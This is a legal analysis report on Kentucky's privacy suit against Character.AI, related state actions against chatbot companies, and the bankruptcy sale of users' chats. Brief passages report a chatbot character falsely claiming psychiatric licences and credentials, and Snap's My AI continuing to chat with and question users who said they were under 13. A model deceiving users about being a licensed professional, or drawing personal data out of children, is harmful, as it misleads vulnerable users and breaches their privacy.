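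The data claims do not depend on who wrote the replies. Suppose a 12-year-old tells a character that she has asthma, and the company uses the message for training. She provided that information, but Kentucky is not trying to hold the company responsible for publishing it. The company could meet its duty by asking her parent for permission or by leaving the chat out of the training data. Neither step would require it to monitor or remove anything that other users can read.

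In the TikTok case, Gabhart separated claims about users' posts from claims about the company's own design choices and public statements, and held that Section 230 did not require her to dismiss the claims about design and statements. TikTok's recommendation system selects other people's videos for viewers, which is closer to publishing than storing a private chat and training on it. The Section 230 defence should therefore be weaker for Character.AI.

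Section 230 could still matter to minor parts of the data case. If Kentucky relied on a character's false promise of confidentiality, the company could point out that a user had written the character's description, perhaps including the claim to be a therapist. It could not make that argument about its own privacy policy. The company might also invoke Section 230 if the model repeated part of one child's chat to another user, but Kentucky could respond that the model had generated the text and that the state's claim was about the earlier training.

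If the company raised Section 230 as a defence, that would not move the case to federal court, as the state notes in paragraph 50. Removal depends on the plaintiff's claims, and a state judge can decide a federal defence.

### The *Garcia* ruling on free speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died. On 24 January 2025, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main constitutional argument was that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations because the public has a right to receive them, whether or not a human wrote the words.

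Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in May 2025. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. In her view, the company had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are also protected.

Conway's ruling left open whether chatbot output can be speech, and she could have returned to the issue with more evidence. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, along with lawsuits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a plaintiff in Florida has urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's use of the same First Amendment defence for ChatGPT.

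*Garcia* also gives little guidance on data. Conway's First Amendment ruling was about what the chatbots wrote, although Garcia (2025) objected in Senate testimony to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Even if a higher court decided that every reply was protected speech, Kentucky could still ask whether the company had lawfully kept and reused what children typed.

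### Do data rules and age checks restrict speech?

A limit on using information can raise a First Amendment problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The law barred drug companies from using the records for marketing but let many others use them for other purposes. The Court suggested that a more general privacy law might have been easier to defend.

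Character Technologies could use *Sorrell* to argue that chats are information, that training turns them into new expression, and that requiring consent therefore burdens speech. Kentucky could reply that its Act applies to businesses across the economy and does not single out a message or viewpoint. Even if the company needs a parent's permission to train on an 11-year-old's chats, it can still use other data to train the model to express any idea.

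In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), an Illinois trial judge considered a similar argument about a facial recognition company that built its database by copying photographs from the internet. She accepted that the data collection involved some speech, but let a claim under the state's biometric privacy law proceed because the law's consent requirement served an important interest in privacy and was not aimed at suppressing expression. Kentucky's interest in protecting children's private conversations is at least comparable, given that the photographs Clearview copied were already public.

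A California case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, gives the company more support. The judge rejected the COPPA argument but still blocked the state's children's design law, partly because she regarded its limits on collecting and using data as limits on speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the law's requirement that companies assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content, but sent the data rules back for closer analysis. The litigation has continued since.

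**The deception claim is easier for the state to defend.** The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, as Gabhart noted in the TikTok order. If Kentucky proves that the company misled users about training, *Sorrell* will be of little help to the company. An order to delete a trained model, which the state has not requested, would be harder to defend because it would remove a tool that adults use to create and receive lawful expression.

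Age checks raise a separate concern, since an adult who must show identification before chatting may decide not to chat. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites with a large share of sexual material that is harmful to minors. The Court relied on the fact that minors have no right to that material. They do have a right to most other speech, including violent video games, as the Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Requiring age verification before any conversation with a chatbot would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the Texas law.

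Count III does not depend on requiring age checks, because it concerns children whose ages the company already knows. Age checks would become an issue if the state won an order under Count II requiring them. A judge could reduce the constitutional risk by ordering the company to exclude chats from training unless it had good evidence that the user was an adult. Users could then keep chatting without identifying themselves.

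### Can a Kentucky court hear the claims against the founders?

A Kentucky court has power over an out-of-state defendant only if the state's long-arm statute, KRS 454.210, covers the case and the defendant has enough connection with Kentucky to satisfy the US Constitution. Character Technologies probably meets both conditions. It sold subscriptions to Kentuckians and kept their data. It also registered to do business in the state in August 2023, although the Secretary of State revoked the registration in October 2024 because the company had not filed an annual report.

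The evidence is slightly weaker than it was against TikTok. Gabhart relied partly on allegations that TikTok collected Kentucky users' locations and let advertisers target particular counties. Kentucky does not allege that Character.AI did either. The company's paid subscriptions and continuing relationship with Kentucky users should still be enough at this stage.

The case against Shazeer and De Freitas is harder. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a court must assess each individual's own contacts with the state and cannot simply attribute the employer's contacts to an employee. Kentucky alleges that both men designed and released a product for a national market that included Kentucky (paragraphs 39 to 44). They could reply that aiming at all 50 states is not the same as aiming at Kentucky in particular. They have some support from *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*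 (2011), in which a divided Court refused to let New Jersey hear a case against a British manufacturer that had targeted the US market as a whole.

The complaint contains little about either founder's role in handling data. Paragraph 39 says Shazeer had "direct authority and control" over several areas, including the company's "data-collection practices", but the state gives no example of a decision he made about storing chats or training on them. It says jurisdiction over De Freitas exists "for the same reasons", but the details in paragraph 42 are about building and releasing the model. Paragraph 43, also about De Freitas, attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because someone copied the sentence from the earlier passage.

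Kentucky also alleges that the defendants acted as one another's agents or "alter ego" and formed a single enterprise (paragraphs 26 and 27). A court that accepted this could attribute the company's Kentucky contacts to the founders. Courts usually want evidence that the owners ignored the company's separate existence, for example by mixing its money with their own, and the complaint contains none.

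Even if the court has jurisdiction over the founders, the state would still have to show that they are personally responsible. A company's officer can be liable for unlawful conduct that he directed or took part in, but not merely because he held the title. For the data claims, the state would need something like an email in which a founder approved training on minors' chats, or evidence that he wrote the relevant part of the privacy policy. Both men left in 2024, so such evidence would support the older consumer protection claims much more than a claim about data practices in 2026.

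The founders must raise the jurisdiction defence in their first response to the lawsuit or lose it. If they raised it and won, Kentucky could still try to sue them in California, because a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction does not decide whether they did anything wrong.

### Federal efforts against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, four weeks before Kentucky sued, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also called for a national law that would override conflicting state laws, but not state child safety protections.

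The Data Protection Act is a poor target for this effort. It does not mention AI, and it applies to a chatbot company's records in the same way as it applies to a supermarket's loyalty card data. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade a court that the Act conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. A national privacy law that replaced state privacy acts would threaten Count III much more directly.

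## How have other states used privacy law over chatbots and children's data?

Utah invoked a general privacy law over children's conversations with a chatbot in June 2025, six months before Kentucky sued Character Technologies. Florida has settled a privacy case against the streaming company Roku, and Texas has investigated Character.AI, though news coverage mentions no Texas lawsuit against it. Most other state suits against AI companies rely on consumer protection law, but Montana and Arkansas added privacy claims when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on how a privacy statute applies to chats.

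### Utah's claims over My AI

Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025, partly over My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023 using OpenAI's technology and offered to users of all ages. Most of the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) challenges addictive design and misleading safety claims under the state's consumer protection law. Count III (paragraphs 269 to 281) is based on the Utah Consumer Privacy Act and is largely about My AI.

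Utah also alleges that Snap denied in its privacy notice that it shared private communications with service providers, while it passed My AI conversations to OpenAI (paragraph 274). This claim covers users of every age, and Utah can prove it without showing what Snap knew about anyone's age. Kentucky's Act also requires a clear privacy notice, but Count III of Kentucky's complaint mentions "adequate disclosures" only in passing.

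Utah also alleges that My AI collected sensitive data, including location and voice data, without clear notice or a chance to opt out (paragraph 276). Snap allegedly kept collecting location data through My AI even when users had turned on Ghost Mode, a setting that limits location sharing.

Utah's definition of sensitive data covers more health information than Kentucky's, since it includes medical history, health conditions and treatment as well as diagnoses. A teenager who tells a chatbot about her treatment for anxiety has probably disclosed sensitive data in Utah, but in Kentucky that is open to dispute. However, Utah requires only notice and an opt-out for sensitive data, while Kentucky requires a company to get consent before using it.

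For children under 13, both states' laws use the phrase "known child" and require compliance with COPPA. Utah's investigators found that when users told My AI they were under 13, it kept chatting and asked for more information (paragraph 277). Utah treats this as evidence that Snap knew, or had reason to know, that it was collecting children's data. "Reason to know" is broader than the statute's "known", and Snap could argue that it didn't know the users' ages because only software had processed their statements.

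A Utah court's ruling on that argument would be useful in Kentucky, where a child may also have given a false birth date at sign-up and then told a character her real age. But Utah may lack evidence that Snap holds a real child's data. Its investigators used test accounts elsewhere in the case, and showing how My AI responds to a test account does not prove that Snap has data from an actual child.

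Utah also prepared its privacy claim more carefully than Kentucky did:

- **Coverage:** Utah used Snap's answers to a subpoena to plead the number of its users in the state, although the public version hides the figures. Kentucky gave no state total.
- **Notice:** Utah sent Snap a letter about the violations on 22 May 2025 and sued 39 days later, alleging that Snap had not cured them (paragraphs 280 and 281). Kentucky's complaint mentions no such letter.
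- **Remedy:** Utah seeks damages, civil penalties and an injunction under its privacy act. Kentucky seeks only a declaration and an injunction under its own.

Utah had more time to prepare, because its act took effect at the end of 2023.

In November 2025, Snap (2025) asked a federal court to stop Utah's enforcement. It argued that Utah was trying to get around an earlier court order blocking the state's social media law, and that the demands in Utah's lawsuit violated the Constitution and Section 230. Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's case on 24 March 2026 because intervening could unduly interfere with the state case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) adds that she found no bad faith in Utah's decision to sue. Her ruling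 left the state case pending and did not decide whether the My AI claims were valid.

The day after they sued Snap, the Utah Attorney General and the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, who enforce the state's privacy law, submitted *A Report Evaluating the Utah Consumer Privacy Act* (2025). They called the act "cutting edge in 2022" but told legislators that they could now amend it to match the protections in other states.

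### What Kentucky was first to do

Kentucky described its case as the first US regulatory suit against a chatbot company, according to *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US* (Swift, 2026). O'Melveny lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government described it more broadly as the first state action "against an AI chatbot".

The broader description overlooks Utah's case against Snap. The Utah Department of Commerce's *First-of-its-Kind Lawsuit Under Utah Consumer Privacy Act for Snap’s Data-Sharing Practices* (2025) announced claims about Snap's chatbot, My AI, and Utah challenged the chatbot's safety as well as its data practices. Kentucky's own description is easier to defend because Snap is a social media company that added a chatbot to an existing app, while Character Technologies' main product is its chatbots.

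Texas sued under a general privacy law before Kentucky did, bringing a case against the insurer Allstate in January 2025 over data about people's driving. Kentucky's case was the first under the Kentucky Data Protection Act, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. It also appears to be the first case a state has brought under a general privacy law against a company whose main product is a chatbot.

### Florida's settlement with Roku

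Florida's case against Roku shows how a state can use a general privacy law when a company avoids learning which users are children, though the case did not involve a chatbot. Florida sued on 13 October 2025 under its consumer protection law and the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a privacy act that took effect in July 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) called the suit the first major enforcement action under that act.

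Florida sued Roku over data that included minors' voice recordings and viewing preferences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Sues Roku Over Minors’ Data, Voice Record Collection* (2025). The state also accused Roku of selling data to companies that identified the people in it, according to MediaPost's *Florida AG Sues Roku Over Privacy*.

Florida's act defines a child as anyone under 18 and treats a child as "known" if the company knows the child's age or wilfully disregards it. In a passage quoted by Orlando Weekly, the state alleged that Roku "buries its head in the sand". Florida argued that Roku knew it had child users but chose not to offer the user profiles that would have identified them.

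Kentucky could not easily copy this argument, because its known-child rule is narrower. The facts differ too, since Character.AI did ask users for their birth dates. Florida's act would also be of little use against Character Technologies. It applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, while the winning bid for Character.AI's whole platform was just over $32 million.

In its case against Roku, Florida had sought civil penalties, clearer disclosures and an end to unauthorised processing of children's data. The Florida Attorney General announced that, under the settlement, Roku will give parents more control over their children's streaming, at an estimated engineering cost of $25 million. Roku expects to introduce the changes nationwide within about a year. It paid no fine, and the settlement includes no finding of wrongdoing. The announcement contains nothing about deleting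 data that Roku had already collected.

The Roku settlement shows that one state's privacy suit can change a product for families in other states. It is less useful to a Kentucky judge, because no court decided what Roku knew or what the act required.

Michigan sued Roku separately in April 2025 under COPPA itself. The Michigan Attorney General (2025) alleged, among other things, that Roku had ignored federal limits on collecting children's voice data.

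### Texas's investigations of Character.AI

Texas has opened two investigations that include Character.AI, on 12 December 2024 and 18 August 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The first also covers 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. The Texas Attorney General opened it under the state's general privacy act and its child safety law, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. The child safety law limits the sharing of minors' data and requires companies to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on a child's account.

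The second investigation covers Meta and Character.AI and relies on consumer protection law. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) reports that Texas is examining whether chatbots presented as therapists misled children into thinking they were getting real mental health support. Texas is also examining privacy and the misuse of data.

The two investigations could cover the same conversation on different grounds. If a 15-year-old told a therapist character about her illness, Texas could ask whether her parents had the required privacy tools, and whether the character's false credentials led her to disclose it. The second question does not depend on whether the user is under 13.

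Texas could use either investigation to gather evidence before deciding whether to plead a privacy claim. It later sued OpenAI on 23 October 2026, alleging breaches of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

### Suits that rely on other laws

In a petition filed on 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania accused Character Technologies of letting a chatbot practise medicine without a licence, a claim that does not address data. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that a character described as a "doctor of psychiatry" told a state investigator that she had practised for seven years and held licences in the UK and Pennsylvania. The company responded that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer.

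Pennsylvania asked the court to stop the conduct immediately. Such an order could protect users of every age from chatbots posing as doctors, and might lead people to disclose less about their health. It would not restrict what the company does with medical details users have already typed.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to PPC Land, one of the suit's ten counts bases a state consumer protection claim on alleged COPPA violations. The Florida Attorney General also argues that people pay for ChatGPT with "valuable consumer data" as well as money, and that the consumer law therefore covers users of the free version (paragraph 176).

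Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, five times the maximum under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act. Florida's consumer law also counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive (paragraph 184).

The privacy nonprofit EPIC reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from collecting or processing minors' data without notice, parental consent, an opt-out and meaningful limits on the amount collected. That would give teenagers more protection than Kentucky's Data Protection Act does. Florida must first persuade the court that its consumer law supports such an order.

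### The October 2026 suits against OpenAI

Eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits share lawyers and large passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without getting proper consent or taking adequate steps to find out which users were children.

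Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, treats Arizona's suit as a guide to the states that rely entirely on consumer protection law. The suit's five main theories concern safety claims, manipulative design, weak age checks and testing, unlicensed professional advice, and security failures. None is mainly about collecting chats or training models on them, though age checks affect whether a company can identify children's data.

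Montana's case is the closest to Kentucky's because it also relies on a general privacy law. Montana alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location data without consent and used manipulative design to undermine users' choices. Montana's act has extra protections for minors, including a requirement that companies get consent before using a "system design feature to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service. A teenager can give that consent, but a parent must give it for a younger child.

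Montana's rule would fit Kentucky's allegation that Character Technologies profited from children's emotional disclosures and engagement. If a company trained its model to keep teenagers talking, Montana could challenge the resulting design under its privacy law, but Kentucky would have to prove that the design was unfair or deceptive under its Consumer Protection Act.

Arkansas relies on a narrower statute, the Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, along with consumer protection and common-law claims. It alleges that OpenAI broke the law in how it collected, used and kept minors' data. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the alleged violations include collecting personal information for targeted advertising and collecting information that does not fit the context of the service. The context rule could matter for chatbots, since a state might argue that a teenager who confides in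 a chatbot does not expect the company to use her words to build new products. The company could reply that improving the service is part of the context.

The eight states seek civil penalties, data deletion and injunctions that could halt some advanced AI testing. Kentucky has not asked for data deletion. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

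The day before, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Kentucky families cannot bring such a case under the Data Protection Act.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws in 2025 specifically for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. These laws mainly govern how the chatbot behaves and what the company tells users, whereas a general privacy law governs what the company does with the record of the conversation.

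California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for users in crisis. If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain sexual content.

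Unlike Kentucky's known-child rule, these duties cover teenagers. Character.AI's age model mainly separates adults from minors, so it could matter more under SB 243 than under Kentucky's Act. SB 243 also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 does not require consent before a company trains on a minor's chats or limit how long the company can keep them. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services, and the law's only express privacy safeguard bars them from including users' personal information in those reports. The crisis protocol may even lead companies to analyse more private messages, since they must detect signs of danger before they can respond.

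In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a draft California ballot measure that would require AI companies to determine users' ages and would limit the sale of minors' data, according to Bloomberg Government. A limit on sales would not stop a company from training its own model on the chats it keeps.

### Which laws reach which data?

The table compares the main cases and investigations.

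| Case | Law behind the data claim | Data at issue | Users covered | Remedy and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Count III | General privacy law | Chats and other personal data | Known children under 13 | Declaration and injunction sought; no ruling reported |
| Utah v. Snap | General privacy law and consumer law | My AI chats, location and voice | All users for notice; known children under 13 for parental consent | Penalties, damages and injunction sought; pending |
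| Florida v. Roku | General privacy law and consumer law | Voice recordings and viewing data | Known children under 18 | New parental controls, no fine; settled |
| Texas investigations of Character.AI | General privacy, child safety and consumer laws | Minors' personal data | Varies by law | No lawsuit reported |
| Montana v. OpenAI | General privacy law with extra rules for minors | Minors' data and precise location | Users under 18 | Penalties, deletion and injunction sought; filed October 2026 |
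| Arkansas v. OpenAI | Children's and teenagers' privacy law | Minors' personal data | Children and teenagers | Penalties, deletion and injunction sought; filed October 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Consumer law, partly based on COPPA | Minors' data | Minors | Limits on collection and use sought; in state court |
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | None | None | Not applicable | Order against unlicensed practice sought; filed May 2026 |

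The laws differ most in how they treat teenagers. Suppose a company trains its model on a 15-year-old's account of her parents' divorce. She is too old for Kentucky's known-child rule, and the divorce is not a subject covered by Utah's rule on sensitive data. Utah could still act if the company's privacy notice did not disclose the training. Montana's and Arkansas's laws are better suited to this case because they include protections for teenagers that apply whether or not a message mentions an illness or a religion.

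Consumer protection law in Kentucky and other states could also apply to the girl's chat about the divorce, but only if the state proves that the company acted deceptively or unfairly. California's SB 243 would require the chatbot to remind her that it is not human, but would not stop the company from using what she told it for training.

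## What happens to the stored chats and to Kentucky's claim in the bankruptcy?

If the bankruptcy court approves the proposed sale, Character.AI's buyer will receive the accounts and chats of adult users but not those of users under 18. The court had not ruled by 5 December 2026. Kentucky can probably continue its lawsuit in the meantime, but it cannot collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy process. Under the Data Protection Act, a transfer in bankruptcy is not a sale of data, so users cannot opt out of it on that ground. The Act's consent rules for sensitive data and known children still apply.

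### The company's assets and the bids

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and Judge Brendan Shannon is hearing the case (number 26-11603). The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The company is selling its assets in two parts. Disney has offered $20 million for one part, which consists of certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The other part is the business, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts.

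The bidder for the business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November. Character Technologies chose it the next day as the opening bidder, whose offer sets a minimum price for the auction. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder had offered $10 million in cash, would take on some of the company's liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if the company sold to someone else.

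Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings will buy the business if that deal falls through. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character Technologies hopes to complete them around 31 December.

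### What the states asked for

Coleman joined the notice that 40 attorneys general filed on 14 October. They described the private conversations the company had stored, including chats about mental health and relationships, and asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. They also reserved the right to challenge a sale later, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

The notice set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that none of them appeared in the template contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November. Judge Shannon had already indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules.

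The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November had more to do with users. In it, Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. However, those promises expire when the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract also depends on a court order that:

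- lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties"
- protects the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the service before the sale
- places no obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia, again including Kentucky, announced an objection on 24 November. They asked the court to reject these terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. The data for sale included IP addresses and location-related records as well as chats.

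According to Hong, the states argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors and chats with sensitive content. They also objected that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the existing privacy policy, according to TechSpot. The states had separately opposed the Disney licence on 11 November.

### What the company answered

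Character Technologies first asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After its name became public, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office and the court's privacy ombudsman withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, and the judge approved it in that role, according to Giella. That approval did not decide whether the company may transfer the chats.

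The company responded to the wider criticism on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It said the buyer was not a "data buyer" and would keep running the service, and that chats would move so existing users could keep their accounts. It also said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 "or their associated data".

This is a substantial concession, but it may be narrower than the states' request. The states asked to exclude chats that people *wrote* as minors, while the company's promise covers the accounts of people who *are* minors. Someone who was 16 and a half in March 2025 will be an adult by the end of 2026, and her old chats could move with her account.

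In March 2025, 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. If those ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 36% of the users, or roughly 750,000, would turn 18 by 31 December 2026, but the actual spread of ages is not public.

The promise also does not protect minors whom the company has mistaken for adults, since their accounts would transfer to the buyer with the rest. The buyer would still get the AI models, including whatever they learned from minors' chats. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them.

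### Which parts of Kentucky's lawsuit can continue?

When a company files for bankruptcy, an *automatic stay* halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it. The stay gives the company time to reorganise or sell its assets, and stops the fastest creditors from taking everything. A parent's private lawsuit over a child's chats would normally have to wait.

Federal law makes an exception for a government enforcing its "police and regulatory power", meaning its authority to protect public health, safety and welfare (11 U.S.C. § 362(b)(4)). The government may continue its case and enforce a judgment "other than a money judgment". Kentucky can therefore ask Judge Shepherd for an order about children's data and enforce that order if it wins.

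An order can cost money to obey without being a money judgment. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to repair its mining sites. By the same reasoning, Kentucky could enforce an order to contact parents or delete chats, even though the company would have to pay staff to carry it out.

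Kentucky can also ask the court to decide how large a penalty the company owes. The appeals court that covers Kentucky allowed Tennessee to do this in a water pollution case, *In re Commerce Oil* (1988). But Kentucky cannot then seize the company's bank account. It must file a claim in Delaware and wait with the other creditors.

The exception is less certain to cover the unjust enrichment claim. In *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), the same appeals court held that a government lawsuit falls outside the exception if it mainly settles private rights and only incidentally serves the public. The company could argue that Kentucky is using Count V to recover value that belonged to individual users. Kentucky could reply that it aims to take away the profits of unlawful conduct. A court would look at what the state is asking for, not at the Kentucky Attorney General's description of the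 case in paragraph 1 as a "civil enforcement action."

| What Kentucky wants | Can it proceed during the bankruptcy? |
|---|---|
| A declaration and injunction on children's data (Count III) | Yes |
| A decision on the size of consumer protection penalties (Counts I and II) | Yes |
| A decision on profits the company must give up (Count V) | Probably, but the company could dispute it |
| Payment of penalties or profits by the company | Only through the bankruptcy process |
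| Claims against Shazeer and De Freitas | Generally yes, because they are not bankrupt |

A bankruptcy judge can still pause a government's case with a separate order. The judge in Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy temporarily halted states' opioid lawsuits this way in 2019. News outlets have reported no such order in Kentucky's case.

### How much could Kentucky collect?

Disney's $20 million and the $24.7 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs total $44.7 million, which is less than the company's reported debts. The company must first pay creditors with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, including its lawyers and bankers, so ordinary creditors may receive only part of what it owes them.

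Kentucky could recover less on a penalty than on an ordinary debt. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, penalties that do not compensate for an actual financial loss rank behind ordinary unsecured debts. Chapter 11 does not automatically apply that ranking, but a Chapter 11 plan must give each objecting creditor at least as much as it would receive in Chapter 7. Other creditors could use that rule to resist sharing the money with Kentucky.

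Suppose $20 million remains for $40 million of unsecured claims, including a $2 million penalty owed to Kentucky. If all the claims rank equally, the state receives $1 million. If the penalty ranks last, the state receives nothing, because all the money goes toward the other $38 million of claims. An order about the chats may therefore be worth more to Kentucky than a large penalty.

### The rule on selling personal information

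In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in bankruptcy after promising never to share customers' information. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress responded in 2005 by adding a privacy rule to the Bankruptcy Code's section on sales, 11 U.S.C. § 363(b)(1).

The rule works in three steps:

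1. The court checks whether the company had a policy, in effect on the day it filed for bankruptcy, that prohibited transferring personal information to unaffiliated parties. If it had none, the rule does not restrict the sale.
2. If it had such a policy, the court asks whether the sale is consistent with it. A policy might prohibit most transfers but allow one as part of a sale of the whole business.
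3. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office must appoint a *consumer privacy ombudsman*. The court may then approve the sale only after considering the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown it would violate other laws.

The ombudsman is an independent expert who investigates the sale and advises the judge on its privacy risks and possible safeguards, but cannot veto it. Judge Shannon ordered the appointment of an ombudsman in the Character.AI case after the states asked for one.

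Character Technologies says its policy permits the transfer, but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office has called the policy ambiguous. According to Hong, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised users not to sell their data. If the policy permits the sale, the sale meets the privacy rule in section 363(b)(1), but the states can still argue that it breaks state law.

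### What happened to 23andMe's data

The closest precedent is the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. The company proposed to sell its business, including the genetic data of its roughly 13 million customers, for $305 million to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki. Kentucky was one of the states that objected to the sale.

More than 30 states initially objected to the 23andMe sale. Many dropped their opposition, but Kentucky, California, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Kentucky wanted express consent from every Kentucky customer before any genetic data moved, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025).

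The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, could not conclude with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's promises to customers. He recommended asking each customer for consent before the transfer. His second choice was to let the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. He considered it much less protective to notify customers and give them a chance to delete their data.

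Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale without requiring consent. The *Memorandum Opinion* of the United States Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri includes three rulings that matter for Character.AI.

**Only the formal privacy policy counts.** Walsh considered the policy in effect when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, not earlier versions or reassuring statements elsewhere on its website. Every version since 2007 had warned customers that their data could be sold with the business.

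**State privacy laws still apply.** Walsh disagreed with 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy allowed it to ignore state restrictions on the sale. He pointed out that, under that theory, a bankrupt video service with a permissive enough privacy policy could sell its subscribers' viewing histories even if a state law prohibited it.

**A company can structure a sale to avoid a consent rule.** Kentucky's genetic privacy law requires express consent before a testing company transfers genetic data to another "person". 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that the subsidiary was not a separate "person" for this purpose, and that the law did not regulate who owned it.

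Walsh also gave weight to the practical result. TTAM would keep the same staff and privacy policy, let customers delete their data permanently, and add new protections. If the states had won, 23andMe could instead have transferred ownership through a Chapter 11 plan. The data would have stayed with the same company, so no consent rule would have applied. But customers would have lost the added protections, and the plan might have cost $20 million.

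### Is Character.AI's sale different?

| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Nonprofit run by the co-founder | New company backed by an investment firm |
| Route for the data | To a subsidiary, which the buyer then acquired | Directly to the buyer, under the November contract |
| Privacy terms after the sale | Existing policy plus new protections | No commitment in the November contract |
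| Kentucky consent rule | Any transfer of genetic data to another person | Processing of sensitive data, with COPPA's rules for known children |

In some respects, the states have a better case than they had against 23andMe. Walsh wrote that a direct sale of assets would raise the consent issue most clearly, and Character Technologies plans to sell its business that way. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards, but a statement on a blog is much harder to enforce than a contract or court order.

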